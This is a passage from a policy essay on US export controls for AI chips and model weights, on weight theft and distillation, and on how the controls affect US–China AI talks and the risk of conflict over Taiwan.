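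The June letter may even have helped these models. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 in the middle of June, while Fable was offline, and anyone could download it and keep it. President Macron of France warned American leaders that month about relying on a country that "from one day to the next can turn off the switch". Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry*, called the fear of a cutoff "a big advantage to open models". That seems right as a prediction about cautious customers, although there is no evidence yet of how many switched because of the letter. Such switching wouldn't change much for a terrorist, who could download the same weights anyway. The slower danger is that it gives more money to developers whose models no government can withdraw, and weakens the developers who are subject to such controls.

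### Stolen weights and distillation

Thieves don't apply for export licenses, so export law can reduce the risk of theft only indirectly, by controlling where companies keep their weights and who works with them. BIS did some of this in the AI Diffusion Rule, which set strict security conditions for storing the most advanced American weights abroad. The rule didn't require a company in California to secure the weights it kept there, where a foreign intelligence service would presumably look first. The conditions for storage abroad ended in November 2026.

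Deemed-export rules could make theft by insiders harder by keeping foreign employees away from the weights. But citizens can steal weights too, and the rules would exclude many of the people who build the security. Limiting how many employees of any nationality can copy the weights, and slowing the outbound connections from the computers that hold them, would be more useful. If a terabyte took a month to leave the building instead of 13 minutes, someone would have a fair chance of noticing. A security law could require these measures of every developer, whereas an export license applies only when a company wants to send something to a foreigner.

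Distillation is harder to stop because the distiller queries the model just as a paying customer does. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might get through in a few weeks, so such accounts are difficult to pick out one at a time. The figures come from an interested party, and they don't measure how much the exchanges improved anyone's model.

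Anthropic's terms already barred these companies from using Claude, and they allegedly got access by hiding who they were. An export ban would have had the same problem, but it would legally require American developers to find out who their customers are, with penalties for those that didn't try. Every developer would then bear the cost of checking, whereas now a company that checks its customers carefully may lose some of them to a competitor that doesn't.

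If the Remote Access Security Act became law and BIS put the most capable models on its control list, the agency could forbid access by named Chinese developers without restricting a British tester or an Indian employee. The models' providers would still need to detect the use of false names and resellers, but recognizing a few dozen organizations is much more manageable than establishing the nationality of several hundred million people.

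## Whether controls help or hinder an agreement with China

The Chinese government could make Chinese developers test their models for dangerous skills or keep the weights private, which American export law can't do. An agreement with Beijing might therefore reduce risks that chip licenses don't affect. People disagree about whether the controls make such an agreement more likely.

Some predict that controls will undermine talks on AI risk, because Chinese leaders won't discuss shared dangers with a government that is trying to hold back their industry. If so, China should cancel or delay talks after the US imposes a new control. Others predict that controls will give China a reason to bargain, since it would gain if the US lifted them. In that case, China should at some point offer a safety commitment in exchange for chips.

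### Talks under Biden

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold official talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023, a month after BIS had tightened the chip rules. Their officials met in Geneva the following May. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. The meeting produced no agreement, and there was no second round before Biden left office. The controls may have contributed to the lack of progress, but so may the approaching American election.

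In November 2024, two years after the first US chip controls, Biden and Xi still agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. The step was modest, since it required no inspections and neither country had announced plans to let a machine decide.

A little over two weeks later, BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory and more chip-making equipment. China retaliated by banning exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in chips and weapons, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026).

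China sometimes punishes the United States by suspending talks. It suspended military and climate talks in August 2022, after the speaker of the House visited Taiwan, and arms control talks in July 2024 over American arms sales to the island. There is no clear case of China suspending talks over chips. It has mostly responded to chip controls with export controls of its own, which is some evidence against the view that chip controls damage talks.

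### The truce of 2025

In April 2025, after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China restricted exports of seven rare earths, which are metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons. That September, the United States extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to any subsidiary of which they owned at least half. China's Commerce Ministry called this "extremely malicious" (Liu, 2025, *Beijing’s anger at ‘extremely malicious’ US move to ramp up pressure*). In October, China broadened its rare-earth restrictions.

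Trump and Xi reached a truce in Busan, South Korea, at the end of that month. China suspended the newer mineral restrictions for a year, and the United States suspended the rule on subsidiaries for the same period.

Washington traded an export control for relief from Chinese restrictions, so controls can work as a bargaining tool. But its own controls had partly provoked those restrictions, and the trade did nothing for AI safety. China also had strong leverage. It produces 99 percent of the world's raw gallium, according to The Straits Times, which reports that Chinese export controls helped pressure Washington to back down.

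*US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (The Business Times, 2026) describes a tacit bargain that the two governments kept after Busan. The United States held off on new technology restrictions while China kept exporting minerals, although American officials complained that rare-earth magnets were arriving too slowly.

### The incident channel of September 2026

At a summit in Washington in September 2026, the US and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The Trump administration calls AI in general "super intelligence", or SI.

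The Chinese Commerce Ministry said the US and China had already held a first dialogue on AI that month as part of the trade talks (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026)). The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reports that US treasury secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng co-led it.

ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent said in a speech on November 10 that he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. In September, however, Trump had said he was reluctant to add guardrails that might cause America to lose its lead.

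Because the AI talks are part of the trade talks, the same officials could fairly easily exchange chips for safety commitments. But if the trade talks collapse, the AI talks may collapse too. Bessent is also in an odd position, since his department directed the writing of the remote-access rule that BIS issued six days after his speech.

The September agreement doesn't clearly support either the prediction that controls hinder talks or the prediction that they encourage bargaining. It came eight months after BIS had made H200 sales possible, so loosening the controls may have helped, but China may also have negotiated because many controls remained.

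### The remote-access rule and the Shenzhen meeting

The rule on remote access was a better test, because Washington announced it only three days before the leaders were due to meet.

| 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| November 16 | The United States announced the rule |
| November 17 | China protested and threatened countermeasures |
| November 19 | The rule took effect, and Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen |
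| November 23–24 | Officials held farm-trade talks in Beijing |
| November 24 | China extended the suspension of its minerals ban to January 27 |
| November 25 | The United States announced plans for new tariffs on China and other countries |
| November 27 | Date set for the next AI dialogue |
| December 14–15 | Date set for the G20 summit in Miami, where Trump and Xi were expected to meet again |

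A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman called the rule "a typical act of economic coercion" (Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*). The Commerce Ministry said the rule went against understandings between the two leaders. It urged Washington to settle differences through consultation, but said China would take countermeasures "if the US persists" (The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*).

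As of early December, Beijing did not seem to have carried out that threat. The farm talks went ahead, and the Commerce Ministry called them "candid, in-depth, and constructive," according to Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). China also continued to suspend its ban on mineral exports to the United States, although it still bars sales to the American military and requires licenses for other sales.

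China's previous suspension of its ban on critical mineral exports lasted a year, while the new one lasts only two months. The shorter period could be a warning, but Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, quoted in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), notes that it runs out at about the same time as the trade truce, which ends on January 10. Either way, Beijing can reconsider the suspension before February 17, when foreign data centers that already serve Chinese companies will need licenses under the American rule.

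Neither government seems to have published a result of the AI dialogue planned for November 27, so it is unclear whether it took place. As of early December, the Miami summit had not yet happened. That meeting will probably settle the future of the tariff truce (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). If the truce lapses, American tariffs on Chinese goods would apparently rise to 40 percent (City News Service, *Daily Buzz*, 2026), which would be a much harder test of whether AI talks can survive a dispute.

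### What Trump and Xi agreed about AI

Xi said in Shenzhen that both countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. Xinhua attributes this to Xi alone and doesn't mention military use.

The next day, Bessent described a more specific agreement to CNBC. He said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" and that it should not act on its own in "major military actions". These standards differ, since a ship's missile-defense system that fires at incoming missiles without waiting for an officer would break the first but perhaps not the second.

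Trump said the same day that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but gave no details of what these would cover (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). He also told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026).

The agreement on military AI did not appear in any written statement after the meeting, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trump, Xi and President Putin of Russia signed a joint declaration in Shenzhen that covers reform of the United Nations, energy, international courts and nuclear weapons. AI isn't among the four main commitments listed in STL.News' *Trump Reveals China Summit Results and AI Plans* (2026).

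What Bessent described would be broader than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but both sides put the 2024 statement in writing. What he described would also be hard to monitor. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, published on the Czech site Centrum.cz, raises the question of whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. If approving the operation is enough, a commander could approve it once in the morning and leave thousands of decisions to machines. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI so that it can decide faster than its opponents, which would leave officers less time to question what a machine recommends.

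The public evidence suggests that the United States and China agree in general that people should stay in control of AI, but only the American side has said that their leaders agreed on a rule for military AI.

### What the sequence can show

The talks continued even though a significant new control took effect on the day of the summit. This is strong evidence that not every new control will end cooperation on AI.

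This case would be weaker evidence if Washington had announced the rule because it expected the talks to survive. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in Biden's White House, thinks the scandal around Jensen Huang drove the timing, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. If Doshi is right, the state of the talks had little to do with the timing, so the case is a fairer test of how controls affect talks.

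But the scandal also gave Beijing a reason to stay calm. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told Bloomberg that Chinese officials blamed the latest controls on divisions in Trump's administration and wanted to protect their relationship with Trump himself (NDTV). They might have reacted more harshly to a rule they thought he had chosen as part of a plan.

We can't tell from the sequence of events what the leaders would have agreed to without the rule. Xi might have put a limit on military AI in writing or said the same thing. Moneycontrol Hindi's *‘AI इंसानों के कंट्रोल में रहे’* (2026) reports that he had already called for human control of AI at the White House in September, so the rule doesn't explain why he said it in November.

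It is also weak evidence about harder agreements, such as an international cap on training, which would require China to give up a great deal. An incident channel requires almost no sacrifice and may help China in an emergency, so even an angry government has reason to keep the channel open.

Chip controls could give the United States something to offer China in an agreement, but they could also make China less likely to accept. Suppose, using invented numbers, that China values the added safety from a cap on both countries at 8 and the progress it would lose at 10. It would refuse the cap. If the United States also offered to lift chip controls, and China valued that at 5, China would come out 3 ahead and accept. But suppose years of controls had made Chinese leaders doubt that the United States would keep its side of the agreement, so that they valued the added safety at only 4. China would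 then be 1 worse off even with the chips, and would refuse. Controls help an agreement only if lifting them adds more to its value for China than the distrust they caused takes away.

### Chips as a bargaining tool

Under Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement, China could buy advanced chips if it met international safeguards. Neither government appears to have publicly suggested such a trade. When the United States opened the way for H200 sales in January 2026, Beijing made no public safety commitment in return. Chatham House criticizes both the Biden and Trump administrations for seeing advanced chips as valuable goods to restrict or bargain with.

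A control is useful for bargaining only if Washington will lift it in exchange for a sufficient concession, but not for less. Trump has often suggested that he might accept less. In August 2025 he said he might let Nvidia sell China a version of its Blackwell chip with 30 to 50 percent less performance. In November 2026 he said he wanted China to get only "older chips", although he would also accept selling it none. Bessent said the same day that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy with a license. But Blackwell will soon be an older chip too, and if Chinese leaders expect to get it by waiting, they have less reason to make a safety commitment in exchange for it.

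Trump wants many other things from China. Before the Shenzhen meeting, he said he would ask Xi to "do more for our farmers" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). If he lifts a chip control in exchange for soybean purchases or a steady supply of magnets, he can't offer that concession again for a promise from China to test its models.

This objection is mostly right, but Washington has many controls and could trade one for minerals and keep another for safety. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consulting firm, told Ng that an easy deal on farm goods could build trust for harder ones. Washington could also reimpose a lifted control, since BIS can act without notice. But China would then have made concessions for something it didn't get to keep, and would probably offer less the next time. Beijing already says the November rule went against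 what the leaders had agreed.

Congress could take the decision on chip controls away from the president. The Democrats won control of both houses in November, and William Yang of the International Crisis Group told Bloomberg that they were signaling that they would push for stricter chip controls (NDTV). If Congress wrote a ban on chip sales into law, Trump couldn't offer to lift it. That would make the controls more dependable for people who want to preserve an American lead but less useful for people who want to trade them for a treaty.

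Washington would have to give up some of the controls to reach a bargain with China, but it needs to keep them to have a lasting lead. Amodei wants to talk to China about safety while keeping the chip controls, and the Trump administration has taken roughly the same position. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade professor quoted in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), thinks the United States wants the two countries to manage risks together while it keeps its technological advantage. China has been willing to discuss incident channels on those terms, but it has much less reason to accept a cap that would keep it in second place.

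It also matters what Washington offers. China has kept most H200s out, and Bessent noted a "paucity of orders", so permission to buy more of them isn't worth much in a negotiation. Remote access may be worth more, because Chinese companies seem to do much of their most advanced training on rented chips, and Beijing protested strongly when China lost some of that access. Dexter Roberts of the Atlantic Council told The Business Times that export controls upset Beijing more than almost anything except perhaps Taiwan.

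Rented chips would also make a promise easier to enforce. Foreign data centers could cut off their Chinese customers as soon as China broke its word, whereas China would keep any chips it had bought. China could likewise resume whatever it had agreed to stop if Washington ended the rentals early, so each side would risk less by going first. However, Chinese companies would keep the models they had trained before the cutoff.

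### Taiwan

Taiwanese factories make nearly all of Nvidia's processors, and some people worry that cutting China off from these chips removes one of its reasons not to attack the island. *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, a brief by the International Center for Law & Economics, sets out the argument. The controls push China to make its own chips, so it depends less on Taiwan, while the United States still depends on Taiwan heavily. Chinese leaders might therefore conclude that a war would hurt the American economy more than their own, which could make them readier to start one.

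The argument is also consistent with the fear that a country falling behind in AI might strike first. A war that stopped chip production in Taiwan would cut off most of American developers' supply of new chips, while Huawei could continue its much smaller production, at least until it ran short of foreign parts.

However, most of that imbalance would exist without the controls. Even if China had bought a fifth of Nvidia's output in 2026, the rest of the world would still have had four times as many chips to lose in a war. Making more chips in Arizona would reduce the imbalance more than selling more to China would.

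China still depends on Taiwan too. ChinaTalk estimated in April that foreign chips that Chinese companies had bought, smuggled or rented made up about two-thirds of China's AI compute, and Taiwan made most of them. Leaky controls therefore preserve some of this dependence. Taiwan also makes many chips for cars, appliances and industrial equipment, which the AI rules mostly don't restrict.

Even a complete loss of AI chips would be a small part of China's losses from a war. At an assumed $25,000 per H100-equivalent, a fifth of Nvidia's 2026 output would be worth about $115 billion, a small fraction of what China earns each year from exports that a war could interrupt. This comparison could be misleading if Chinese leaders think AI will decide which country dominates the world, because they would then value the chips far above their price. But in that case, having fewer chips would also leave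 China's military weaker and less confident of winning.

Lifting the controls might not restore much dependence, since Beijing turned away most of the H200s it could have had. Its claim to Taiwan is also decades older than the island's chip industry.

There is very little evidence on either side. The International Center for Law & Economics offers its argument only as a possibility and doesn't cite any Chinese officials who reason this way. Reuters' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026) reports that Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the United States should do the "right thing" on Taiwan to avoid major setbacks in relations, but it doesn't report that he connected this warning with chips.

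The absence of a war since 2022 is also weak evidence about whether the controls affect the risk of one. If the chance of war without the controls had been 1 percent a year, the chance of four years of peace would have been 96 percent. If the controls had doubled the annual risk, the chance of peace would still have been 92 percent. Better evidence would be internal Chinese assessments of an invasion that treat the loss of Taiwanese chips as an important drawback, or that stopped doing so as Huawei's output grew.
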